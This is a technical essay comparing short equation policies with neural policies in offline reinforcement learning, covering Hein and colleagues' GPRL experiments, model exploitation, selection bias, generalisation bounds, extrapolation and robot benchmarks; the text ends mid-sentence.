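force = 38.8 × pole angle + 10.1 × angular velocity + 2.8 × cart position + 3.9 × cart velocity

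The regulator's formula has the same variables and signs as the 13-symbol law that GPRL evolved. Its coefficient for the angle is 3.8 times that for the angular velocity, compared with 3.5 times in the evolved law. So for this problem, a standard calculation leads to much the same formula as an evolutionary search. The regulator receives a somewhat higher penalty, perhaps because it minimises a different cost function and assumes unlimited force.

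### How much of the difference is model exploitation?

Hein and colleagues calculated the regulator from a linear fit and did not optimise it on the neural world model, so it cannot have exploited that model's errors. Yet its penalty was still 0.78 higher on the true system than on the model. Most of the increase for the equations (0.83) and the neural policy (1.00) therefore probably has a cause that affects every controller. The true system may be harder to control than the model, or the test may have used harder starting states.

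If we take 0.78 as the baseline, the penalty increased by about 0.05 more than that for the equations and 0.22 more for the network. This is consistent with the network having exploited the model more, but an increase of this size is weak evidence of exploitation. The PID controller's penalty increased by 1.01, as much as the network's, although the controller has only a few constants, which a person set using a standard tuning recipe.

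Comparing simpler and more complex policies of the same kind gives better evidence. With two rules, the tuned fuzzy method had a penalty of 2.02 on the world model and 2.72 on the true system. With four and six rules, the median penalties fell as low as 1.82 on the model but only to 2.69 on the true system. Hein calls this a strong hint that the larger rule sets exploited the model's inaccuracies.

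The results for the equations are similar. The 13-symbol law had a penalty of 2.00 on the model and 2.73 on the true system, while the best equations of any complexity averaged 1.88 and 2.71. In both cases, the added complexity improved the result on the model by 0.12 or more but hardly changed the result on the true system. Neither comparison involves a neural policy, so network training cannot explain the difference.

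### Ten neural policies instead of one

The 2017 study reports one neural policy per problem. Hein and colleagues do not say whether they trained others, or whether they used regularisation (measures that keep a network from fitting errors, such as penalising large weights or stopping the training early). The complexity limit on equations is itself a kind of regularisation, so a network trained without any would be at a disadvantage that has little to do with whether a policy is an equation.

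Hein's thesis is more informative because it compares ten neural policies with ten GPRL runs on each problem. He trained the networks by particle swarm optimisation. The networks for the mountain car and cart-pole balancing were smaller than those in the 2017 study, with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and complexity scores of 321 and 481 respectively.

He also added a fourth problem, the cart-pole swing-up, in which the pole can start at any angle, including hanging straight down. The table shows the average penalties.

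| Problem | Policy | World model | True system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Network | 41.59 | 43.31 | 1.72 |
| Mountain car | Equation | 41.06 | 42.97 | 1.91 |
| Cart-pole balancing | Network | 1.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Cart-pole balancing | Equation | 1.88 | 2.71 | 0.83 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Network | 36.2 | 40.1 | 3.9 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Equation | 39 | 49 | 10 |
| Industrial benchmark | Network | 5,768 | 6,280 | 512 |
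| Industrial benchmark | Equation | 5,660 | 6,150 | 490 |

The rows for cart-pole balancing contain the same results as the 2020 comparison, so the two publications should count as one experiment.

If the networks had exploited the world model more than the equations did, they should have outperformed the equations on the model but not on the true system. This happened only in cart-pole balancing.

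On the mountain car and the industrial benchmark, the equations did better than the networks on both the world model and the true system, but they lost about as much in the transfer from one to the other. For the industrial benchmark, the increases of 490 and 512 are indistinguishable given the standard errors, which are 50 for both of the equations' averages.

Hein gives a different explanation for the networks' weakness on the industrial benchmark. Some equations beat the best of the ten networks on the world model, and he suspects that the particle swarm got stuck in a mediocre solution because it had to adjust thousands of network weights at once. If so, the equations won because a short formula is easier to optimise, and the networks might do as well with a better training method.

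The 2017 result for this benchmark fits model exploitation better, since the network outperformed the median equation on the world model. But that result comes from only one network. Hein's ten networks all did well on the world model, but their penalties on the true system ranged from about 6,100 to 6,400, while the equations averaged 6,150. A comparison with a single network could therefore have gone either way by chance. The complexity at which the equations overtook the network also changed, from 11 in the 2017 study to 16 in the thesis.

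On the swing-up task, the networks did better than the equations on both the model and the true system. Hein counts a penalty of up to 50 as a success, and by this standard all ten networks succeeded. The equations averaged 49, with a standard error of 7, so their quality varied a lot between runs. One run found an excellent policy with a complexity score of 20 and a penalty of 36.5:

force = −0.76 × position − 0.2 × angle + 1.34 / (position + velocity + 5.51 × angle + angular velocity)

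None of the other nine runs produced an equation this good. The sum in the denominator resembles the balancing law. But because the formula divides by this sum, the force is strongest when the sum is close to zero and reverses when the sum changes sign. The formula is short, but how it gets the pole from hanging down to standing upright is hard to see.

Hein found that the penalty on the world model was a good guide to which swing-up equations would work on the true system. Operators could therefore avoid most of the bad equations by repeating the search and using the penalty to choose among the results. The finding also means that model error was a smaller problem on this task than the search itself, which often failed to find a good formula.

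Online planning gave very different results outside cart-pole balancing. On the swing-up task, its penalty rose from 37.1 on the world model to 37.8 on the true system, the best result of any method. On the industrial benchmark, it rose from 5,835 to 6,029, level with the evolved fuzzy rules and better than the equations and the networks. Planning is the least restricted of these methods because it can choose any sequence of actions, so a lack of restrictions does not always lead to poor transfer. Transfer seems to depend heavily on the problem and the quality of its world model.

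Other short policies, such as fuzzy rules, seem to share whatever advantage the equations have over networks. On the industrial benchmark, the evolved fuzzy rules had a penalty of 6,030 on the true system, compared with 6,150 for the equations.

### What the starting states test

Part of the difference between penalties on the model and on the true system may come from the starting states rather than the model. Hein gives this explanation for the fuzzy policies on the mountain car, which he trained from one random set of starting states and evaluated from another. The results for online planning fit his explanation, since it needs no training beforehand and had nearly the same penalty on the model (43.04) and the true system (43.1). A similar effect could account for some of the increase in penalty in cart-pole balancing, where the regulator's results also suggest a common cause.

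Running every policy from both sets of starting states, on both the world model and the true system, would separate the effect of the starting states from the effect of the model. If a policy did worse on the true system from the same starting states, the model would have to be the cause. These runs would be easy to do because all the systems are simulated.

The starting states also limit what the experiments can show about unfamiliar situations. In the 2017 cart-pole experiment, Hein and colleagues started the recorded runs with the pole at any angle from −0.7 to 0.7 and the cart at any position from −2.4 to 2.4. A run fails if the pole or the cart goes beyond these limits, so a test cannot start from an angle or position outside the range that the batch covers. The mountain car batch likewise includes starts from the whole track.

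The starting states Hein describes for training the fuzzy cart-pole policies are well inside this range, with angles between −0.5 and 0.5, positions between −2 and 2, and both velocities at zero. The tests on the true system therefore show how well a policy transfers from the world model when it starts from new states in a familiar range. They give little evidence of how an equation or a network behaves in regions without records.

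The coverage may be less even than these ranges suggest. The 10,000 transitions in the cart-pole batch come from about 100 random runs of 100 steps each. Random pushes do not keep a pole upright for long, and after a failure the simulator holds the state fixed until the run ends. Unless the researchers removed these steps, many of the transitions may show a pole that has already fallen. The world model would then have learned how the pole moves from considerably fewer than 10,000 examples. Some combinations of angle and speed might be rare in the batch, even though each value on its own is within the recorded range.

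One could test behaviour in unfamiliar regions by leaving part of the range out of the batch. For example, it could contain only runs in which the cart stays left of the centre, and the test could start with the cart on the right. The balancing laws treat both sides alike, reversing only the direction of the force, so they should work well there. A neural policy would have to learn this symmetry or have it built in. But the equations would have this advantage only because the cart-pole is symmetric. If the track sloped on one side, the same formula would still mirror the force and could be wrong.

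## Theoretical reasons why a short formula might generalise better

Hein and colleagues attribute the equations' success on the true dynamics to their restricted structure, but do not explain why a restriction should help. There are three plausible reasons. A restricted search has less scope to find a policy whose performance the world model overestimates. A small set of policies allows a tighter statistical guarantee. A simple form may also extrapolate sensibly to regions that the batch does not cover.

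### Picking the best of many candidates

For any policy, we can write:

return on the model = true return + error

The error can be positive or negative. A search keeps the policy with the highest return on the model, so the chosen policy tends to have a favourable error as well as a good true return. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is one of the causes of model exploitation.

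The effect is easiest to calculate if all candidates have the same true return and their errors are independent draws from one normal distribution. The winner is then the candidate with the most favourable error.

| Candidates | Expected overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A cart-pole search with GPRL scores about a million formulas. Under these assumptions, the top-scoring formula would look almost five standard deviations better than it is.

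Real candidates differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller. In a correction to their original paper on the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies the same effect in language models, gives a formula for it. Leaving out errors that all candidates share, it is:

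overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the number from the table. If 80% of the variance among 100 candidates is real, the winner's score is too high by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations.

The errors are not independent either. GPRL evaluates all its candidates with the same world model and starting states, and many candidates are nearly identical. Formulas with 7 × angle and 7.1 × angle visit almost the same states, so the model's errors are almost the same for both. An error that all candidates share cannot change their ranking. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate for a million candidates would fall from 4.9 to about 1.5 standard deviations.

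*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) reports that, when selecting language models and classifiers, scoring all candidates on the same test items led to a much smaller overestimate than giving each candidate its own items. GPRL's shared starting states should help for the same reason. But the paper also proves an upper limit on the overestimate when the errors are not normal. For 100 independent errors with equal variance, this limit is about 7 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for normal errors. Such errors are plausible in simulated runs, where a model may be nearly right about most policies and very wrong about a few.

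The selection effect also operates inside the search, when GPRL keeps or rejects altered constants. Suppose an alteration lowers the true return by e, and the model's error in estimating the change is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. The model then predicts an improvement about 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the error averages 1.53e in these cases, so the search would accept the harmful alteration with an average estimated gain of about 0.5e.

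All of this applies to networks as well as formulas, because training a network also means choosing the weights that look best on the model. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that, in general, optimising an estimate biases it favourably, and links this bias to overfitting.

How differently the candidate policies can behave matters more than how many there are, and the number does not favour equations anyway because GPRL tries so many. Suppose the cart-pole's world model wrongly predicts that the pole steadies itself when the cart's position is between 1.5 and 1.6. A network can learn a special action for that range and leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged, but a linear law has only one coefficient for position. Any change that exploits the error therefore also changes the force everywhere else, which usually loses more reward than it gains.

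However, a short formula gives little protection against a world-model error that affects the whole state space. If the model leaves out a delay between the command and the force, strong corrections look better than they are at every position, so training can raise a linear law's coefficients. On the true system, the delayed corrections could make the pole swing more and more.

Selecting policies by their scores on a world model is worse than ordinary selection by noisy scores, because a policy also decides which states it visits. *Offline Learning for Scalable Decision Making* (Fu, 2021) gives the example of driving data recorded entirely at low speed on local roads. It would be hard to learn motorway driving from such data. If the model's predictions for high speeds happen to be too optimistic, the search will favour policies that drive fast.

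### Counting the possible policies

Statistical learning theory gives a bound on the gap between a policy's average return over the simulated runs and its expected return over all possible starting states. The bound depends directly on how many policies the search could produce.

Take a single policy, fixed in advance, whose returns lie between 0 and 1, and run it from n independent starting states. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average is off by more than ε:

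probability ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

For N policies, the chance that at least one average is off by more than ε is at most N times as large. (This step is the union bound.) If we set the result to 5% and solve for ε, we get:

ε = √[(ln N + ln 40) / (2n)]

With 95% confidence, all N averages are within ε of their expected values, including the average of whichever policy the search selects. The table shows ε for 1,000 starting states, the number that GPRL used for the mountain car and the cart-pole.

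| Possible policies | ln N | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.04 |
| A million formula structures without constants | 13.8 | 0.09 |
| The same structures with five 32-bit constants | 124.7 | 0.25 |
| A network with 151 weights of 32 bits | 3,349 | 1.29 |

The network is the mountain car policy, which has 130 connection weights and 21 biases. Its bound is above 1, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1.

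N must count every policy the search could have returned, even those it never tried, because earlier results determine what it tries next. Extra structures add little to the error. Multiplying their number by 42 million, the number of ways to choose four of the industrial benchmark's 180 inputs, raises the error only from 0.09 to 0.13. Constants add far more, because each one adds 32 bits.

This is a weaker argument for equations than it first appears, because the starting states are simulated and we can use more of them. With about 27,000 starting states, the network would have the same bound of 0.25 as the formulas with five constants. That is a small number compared with the billion simulated runs that GPRL carries out in a single cart-pole search.

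The bounds are also too loose to explain the measured results. In the 2020 cart-pole comparison, penalties could range from 0 to about 32, so an error of 0.25 corresponds to about 8 penalty points, far more than the equations' 0.12-point lead over the network.

A network can generalise well even if its bound is above 1, although counting alone cannot guarantee that it will. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million parameters, according to Fu, and its training images came from a collection of about 14 million. Even if it had trained on all of them, the bound on its error rate would be about 7, yet it classified new images well. Large networks can generalise because training does not pick arbitrarily from all possible weights, which the count does not include.

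The bound measures a policy's complexity in bits, so it gives equations no inherent advantage. With 8-bit weights, the same 151-weight network would have a bound of 0.65, while a formula with 50 32-bit constants would have a worse bound of 0.75.

The most important limitation is that the guarantee covers only the sampling of starting states. If the world model is wrong, using more starting states makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error. The guarantee also does not cover regions missing from the batch.

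### What an error in the world model adds

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an upper bound on the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the true system. It can be proved by considering runs that follow the true system for some number of steps and the model after that. Moving the switch one step later changes the return only through the model's error at that step. These changes add up to the difference in return between a run entirely on the model and a run entirely on the true system.

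Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that we scale the discounted return so that it also lies between 0 and 1. The lemma then gives:

|return on the model − true return| ≤ ε_r + γ · ε_p / (1 − γ)

Here ε_r is the largest error in the predicted reward, and ε_p is the largest error in the predicted probability of any event at the next step, such as the pole being past a certain angle.

We divide by 1 − γ because a wrong next state affects every later reward. With the cart-pole's discount factor of 0.97, perfect reward predictions and an ε_p of 1%, the two returns can differ by up to 0.32. For a million structures without constants, adding this to the error of 0.09 from the counting table gives a total of 0.41. Additional starting states reduce only the 0.09.

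The cart-pole has no randomness, so this version of the lemma would count a predicted angle as completely wrong even if it were off by a tiny amount. A variant for systems without randomness multiplies the size of the prediction error by how steeply the future return changes with the state. Small errors therefore matter most where the return changes sharply, such as near the angle beyond which the cart can no longer keep the pole from falling.

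The lemma contains no term for the complexity of the policy. Complexity matters only if it affects which states the policy visits, because the model has to be accurate in those states. If a new policy visits some states ten times as often as they appear in the batch, its average prediction error can be up to ten times the batch average. If those states don't appear in the batch at all, the batch average places no limit on the error. A short formula can easily reach states outside the batch. For example, the policy "always push right with full force" is very short, but it soon drives the cart off the track.

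Hein and colleagues report that, for the smooth dynamics typical of many industrial problems, a neural world model's training errors are excellent indicators of how useful the model will be for training policies. We would expect this if the policies stay close to the recorded states, but the lemma gives no reason to expect it when they move away from those states.

### Far from the data

Outside the recorded region, the mathematical form of a policy largely determines what it does.

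| Form | Behaviour far from the data |
|---|---|
| ReLU network | Becomes a straight line in each direction |
| tanh network | Settles at a constant in each direction |
| Linear law | Keeps the same coefficients everywhere |
| Polynomial | The highest power takes over |
| Quotient | Can become enormous where the denominator is near zero, or fade to nothing |

A ReLU network is built from neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the predictions of such networks become almost perfectly linear just outside the training data, and proved this for very wide two-layer networks. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proved that, as inputs grow, the outputs of ReLU networks of any fixed size become linear and those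 of tanh networks become constant.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3. All of them fit well inside this range. A ReLU network that continues along the tangent at x = 3 would predict about 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. Outside the training range, a network of sigmoid neurons (S-shaped, like tanh) levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU, predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

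A ReLU network can, however, learn the absolute value of x and extrapolate it almost perfectly, because that function consists of two straight lines. Xu and colleagues proved that wide ReLU networks can also learn a linear function everywhere, provided the training data extend in all directions. In their experiments, the networks often failed when some inputs had been only positive during training.

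Linear laws have an advantage when the best action is a linear function of the state. Data from forward motion alone can then be enough to determine the law's coefficients, which also apply in reverse. A ReLU network could fit the same data equally well and behave differently in reverse. Both would fail if one of the inputs never varied in the data, because that input's coefficient could then have any value.

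In control, the difference between a linear law and a tanh network is often smaller than it appears in the table, because actuators have limits. In the 2017 cart-pole experiment, the force could not exceed 10 newtons, so a linear law also gives a constant force once it reaches this limit. An engineer can tell from the linear law's coefficients which way it will push, but would have to calculate the tanh network's final force separately for each direction in the state space.

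Other short formulas are riskier. Take the policy

u = −x + 0.1x³

where x is the deviation from a target. Between −1 and 1, it differs from u = −x by at most 0.1, so both would probably score about the same on data from this range. Beyond about 3.2, the cubic term is larger than the linear one, and the policy pushes the system away from the target.

Quotients have two weaknesses. Their output can become enormous where the denominator is near zero, as in the controller for the physical cart-pole, and negligible where the denominator is large. In the swing-up policy with complexity score 20, for example, the last term shrinks as the sum in its denominator grows.

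Experiments show that how well a learned equation generalises depends heavily on whether it has the right form. The equations in these experiments are models that predict how a system moves, not policies. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) trained a network whose neurons compute sines, cosines and products, and read off a formula from it. For a pendulum, the training angles and speeds ranged from −2 to 2. The method found the correct sine law, and on test data that extended to −4 and 4, the formula's error was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for a tanh network. The method did much worse on a pendulum attached to a cart, because the true equations contain a division and the method did not include one.

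Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, added division. Over ten runs on the cart and pendulum, the median error outside the training region fell to 0.06, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary network. But the error was 4.20 in the worst run and 17.2 in Eureqa's worst run, while always predicting zero would have given 0.96. The ordinary network's error was 0.19 in its worst run, so it was less accurate than a good formula but much more consistent across runs.

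The simplest formula that fits is also not always the right one. In one test from *Extrapolation and learning equations*, the true law needed at least six units in the network, but the method selected a five-unit formula that was a good approximation over the tested range. Sahoo and colleagues found that their method often could not identify the right formula using only data from the training region and a preference for simplicity. About 40 data points from outside that region were usually enough to identify it, and with these points, the preference for simplicity made the selection worse.

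Someone who learns a policy from a recorded batch does not have such points. A short formula may also not exist. A pendulum follows a short law of motion, but the best way to control it may involve switching between quite different actions. Linear laws suit the balancing task because the system is nearly linear when the pole is almost upright. No single linear approximation covers all the angles of the swing-up task, and GPRL often failed to find a good equation for that task.

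Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its data only if its structure matches the process that generated the data. This seems too strict for policies, because an action in the right direction is often good enough for control. The one-symbol mountain car policy, action = velocity, is not optimal, but it adds energy to the car's swing on a hill of any shape. A short formula can still get the direction wrong, and some of the simple controllers in the later section on proofs are less robust than complex ones.

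A functional form can help a model generalise without being short. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with the activation function x + sin²(x), and these could continue a sine wave far beyond the training data, which ReLU and tanh networks could not.

GPRL selects formulas by scoring them on a neural world model, which also has to extrapolate. The mountain car and cart-pole models are ReLU networks, so outside the batch they continue the dynamics roughly in straight lines. If the true dynamics are curved there, the search may reject a formula that has the right form and would have worked, and keep one that would not.

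### Other ways to limit model exploitation

Restricting policies to short formulas is one way to stop a search from exploiting a world model. Other ways are to regularise a network's weights, or to measure where the world model is unreliable and keep the policy away from those regions. A common way to measure unreliability is to train several world models on the same batch from different random starting weights, because their predictions are usually similar where there are many records and differ where there are few.

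The search can then subtract a penalty for disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the policy should be about uncertain actions. Researchers call this caution pessimism. A learner that can experiment should instead try uncertain actions to learn about them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner with a fixed batch gets no new data from such actions, so optimism only leads it to overrate them.

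Pessimism addresses the selection problem directly. Suppose the uncertainties along a policy's run add up to a total U, the error in its return is never larger than U, and we subtract U from the return on the model. The result can never exceed the true return. It can also never be more than 2U below it, because the model may underrate the policy by U before we subtract another U. The search picks the policy with the highest penalised return, so:

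true return of the chosen policy ≥ true return of any other policy − 2U of that other policy

If the batch covers one good policy well, a pessimistic search will find one nearly as good, however many overrated candidates there are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with choosing the policy with the highest unpenalised estimate, where the guarantee depends on the worst error among all the candidates. Keeping the set of policies small therefore matters much less in a pessimistic search, although the guarantee depends on the uncertainty estimates being large enough.

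*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested both ensembles and penalties. Its method, NEUBAY, trains a neural policy with memory on an ensemble of 100 world models. Each simulated run uses one of the models, and the policy can learn during the run what kind of system it is in. A run stops if the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the batch. The table shows average scores on 12 datasets from simulated walking robots, where 100 is roughly expert level.

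| World models | Penalty (λ) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80.1 |
| 20 | 0 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 65.9 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 73.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 57.4 |

The larger ensembles clearly helped, even without a penalty. A trick that works on only one of 100 models hardly raises the average return, so training does little to reinforce it. A mild penalty made almost no difference to the average, and a strong one did harm.

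Ni and colleagues use two slot machines to illustrate how pessimism can do harm. The batch contains only plays on the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic policy will always play that machine, even if the second pays out far more often. NEUBAY's policy tries the second machine briefly and then settles on the better one. Trying the untested option is sensible for slot machines but could be unacceptable in a power plant, where one bad trial may damage the equipment.

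Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one dataset from a hopping robot, but even the smallest penalty lowered the average on four maze datasets from 43.2 to 5.0. On the walking robots, VIPO, the best method that relies on pessimism, averaged 83.6, slightly more than NEUBAY's 80.1. MOPO, an early example from 2020, averaged 70.3.

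These results show that neural policies, which are not short formulas, can perform well despite imperfect world models. But Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. Although this is common in the field, a plant operator with only a recorded batch of data cannot do it.

An ensemble can also be confidently wrong, because all its models learn from the same records and may make the same mistake. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the data, especially when coverage is limited, and that penalties need careful tuning. Its method avoids choosing one penalty in advance by producing a Pareto front of policies with different degrees of optimism, much as GPRL produces one for complexity and performance.

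Models may also disagree about something that hardly affects the return. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalises disagreement about the future return instead of the next state. The method also ends a simulated run when its state and action look too unlike the batch. Fang, Zhang and colleagues report more accurate predictions over many steps and higher returns on standard benchmarks, particularly where the data were sparse or the dynamics irregular.

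All of these remedies would work for equations too. GPRL needs only a score for each formula, so it could average the returns over several world models and subtract a penalty when the models disagree. With ten models, a cart-pole search would take about a trillion simulated steps instead of 100 billion. Hein and colleagues used a single world model for each problem, with no penalty for uncertainty, so their experiments cannot show whether equations would keep their advantage over a neural policy trained with these safeguards.

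## Walking robots and other harder benchmarks

The cart-pole has four state variables and one action. Researchers who want a harder test often use simulated robots that have to run, such as these three from the physics simulator MuJoCo:

| Robot | Build | Inputs | Actions | Complexity score of a full linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg | 11 | 3 | 129 |
| HalfCheetah | A front and a back leg | 17 | 6 | 402 |
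| Walker2d | Two legs, upright | 17 | 6 | 402 |

The policy reads the positions and speeds of the body and joints and sets the torque of each motor. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps, but for Hopper and Walker2d it ends early if the robot falls.

The last column applies the Siemens weights to a policy in which every action is a weighted sum of all the inputs. For HalfCheetah, even this simple policy is more than ten times as long as the industrial benchmark policy with a score of 29. A formula for these robots can stay short only if it ignores most of the inputs.

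### Copying a gait from recordings

MacInnis and Heywood (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used two state-of-the-art symbolic regression methods to fit formulas to recordings of a neural policy controlling these three robots. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The network and XGBoost matched the original policy's performance, but the formulas did not, apparently because their errors compounded.

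Small errors can take the robot into states missing from the recordings, as with the do-nothing formula described earlier. This is much more dangerous in long runs. If a policy had a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake from which the robot could not recover, it would get through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formulas probably could not fit the neural policy closely enough to keep the robot near the recorded states. Hein and colleagues suspected something similar when imitation failed on the industrial benchmark. Thin coverage cannot fully explain the robot result, because the network and XGBoost learned from the same recordings. Neither result is evidence against GPRL, which does not imitate a network.

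### Decision trees of different sizes

It is easy to measure how a decision tree's performance depends on its size. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether the knee angle is above some value, and each final branch (a leaf) holds one fixed action.

In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) trained trees on nine data sets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning. The data sets contain recordings of the same three robots. The table shows average scores, where 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy.

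| Size limit | One tree | One tree per action |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 3 or 8 leaves | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| Depth 20 and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 | 38.1 |
| Depth 30, any number of leaves | 63.6 | not tested |

XGBoost with 1,000 trees averaged 76.8. Koirala and Fleming, whose training method Polenciuc followed, had reported 80.9 for XGBoost on the same data sets.

Polenciuc regards 32 leaves as roughly the most a person can follow, and trees of that size hardly worked. But a single tree with 32 leaves can produce only 32 different actions, which seems too few for a smooth gait. A formula's output can change continuously with its inputs, so the poor scores of small trees are only weak evidence about how well short equations would perform.

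The type of recording also mattered. These are averages over the three robots, with the best single tree for each data set:

| Recordings | Single tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| One partially trained policy | 67.4 | 65.1 |
| Transitions logged during training | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| Partially trained and expert policies | 77.5 | 94.9 |

A large tree performed about as well as XGBoost when all the data came from one policy, but worse when the data came from several. Mixed data usually cover more states, but they also contain more bad actions, so a model that learns by copying has to distinguish good behaviour from bad.

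Koirala and Fleming's method gives the model an extra input, the reward that the recorded run went on to collect. When the model controls the robot, the user requests a high total reward, and the program subtracts what the robot has already collected. This worked erratically for single trees. On one Hopper data set, a tree scored 113.5 when the requested total was 0.90 on the normalised scale, and 58.6 when it was 0.85. To predict the tree's next action, an engineer has to know the reward collected so far as well as the robot's state, so the tree is much less readable than it looks.

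The trees' scores probably somewhat overstate their performance. Polenciuc tried about 20 requested returns in the true simulator and kept the best, which helps every model. But Polenciuc also chose the trees' settings from a large grid, while using only one configuration for XGBoost.

### Searching with a live simulator

Much of the research on equation policies for harder tasks tests candidate equations in the true simulator rather than relying on a recorded batch of data. The search therefore cannot exploit errors in a learned world model, and it is not limited by gaps in the recorded data. Success in this setting shows that a good formula exists and that a search with simulator access can find it, but an operator who has only a log may still be unable to do so.

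*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called deep symbolic policy, in which a recurrent neural network writes formulas one symbol at a time. The probability of each symbol depends on the symbols already written. Each finished formula then controls the system in the simulator, and its average return is its score. Training uses only the best formulas in the latest group and makes the network more likely to write similar ones. This "risk-seeking" rule suits the problem because the user needs only one excellent formula.

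The search is much harder when a policy has to control several actions, because a good formula for the knee will score badly if the hip and ankle move at random. Landajuela and colleagues therefore train a neural policy first. They search for a formula for the first action while the neural policy controls the others, then fix that formula and move on to the second action, continuing until formulas control every action. The formulas can behave differently from the neural policy if that earns a higher return.

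Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, learn a formula directly, without a neural policy. Like the equation-learning networks of Sahoo and colleagues, their method starts with a network whose units compute sines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients, so the network is itself a very large formula. Each connection has a probability of being kept, and training gradually reduces the number of connections until a compact formula remains. Gradient descent adjusts the constants and the structure at the same time. A separate neural network estimates the value of actions during training, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

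The next table shows returns, so higher is better. The "imitation" column shows the returns of a formula that Landajuela and colleagues fitted to the recorded actions of the best available neural policy.

| Task | Actions | Best of seven neural methods | Imitation | Deep symbolic policy | Gradient-trained formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 1,000 | 212 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 94.0 |
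| Pendulum | 1 | −145 | −1,207 | −155 | −152 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 1 | 9,360 | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 |
| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | 1 | 893 | −19 | 892 | 890 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 277 | 56 | 261 | 284 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2,744 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 |
| Bipedal walker | 4 | 314 | −111 | 312 | 309 |

(This Hopper is a different version, with more inputs than the one in the offline data sets, so its returns are not comparable with theirs.)

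Imitation worked on the mountain car, as it did for Hein and colleagues, but failed nearly everywhere else. The comparison with deep symbolic policy is more informative than most because both methods generate formulas with a recurrent network. The main difference is that imitation scores formulas by their agreement with recorded actions, while deep symbolic policy scores them by return. Imitation also used much less experience, with 1,000 recorded runs per task compared with between 400,000 and 2 million for deep symbolic policy.

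Landajuela and colleagues reported that their formulas, found by deep symbolic policy, had a better average rank than all seven neural methods. They had run three searches per action and kept the best policy, which meant twelve searches for the bipedal walker. Guo, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison but also gave the neural methods the best of three attempts. Deep symbolic policy then had an average rank of 4.6 among ten methods, behind three neural methods (2.9, 3.0 and 4.1) and the gradient-trained formulas (3.5).

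Average rank is a poor measure here because it can separate policies that perform almost identically. On the double pendulum, four of the neural policies score within one point of each other, at about 9,360, yet each gets a different rank. A more useful comparison is between the gradient-trained formulas and soft actor-critic, the neural method whose training procedure they use. The formulas did better on three tasks and tied on the cart-pole. Their largest shortfall was 6.5%, on Hopper.

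In a live simulator, formulas came close to neural policies on tasks with up to four actions, but five of the eight tasks have only one action, and some are very easy. On the double pendulum, deep symbolic policy produced a formula with a single variable that came within about 2% of the best network.

### How readable the longer formulas are

The gradient-trained cart-pole formula is as short as one could wish:

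force = 17.17 × pole angle + 1.2 × angular velocity

The equation plainly leaves out the cart's position, so nothing pulls the cart back to the centre. It still got the same return as the neural policies, presumably because the runs end before the drift matters.

On Hopper, the first of the three formulas is:

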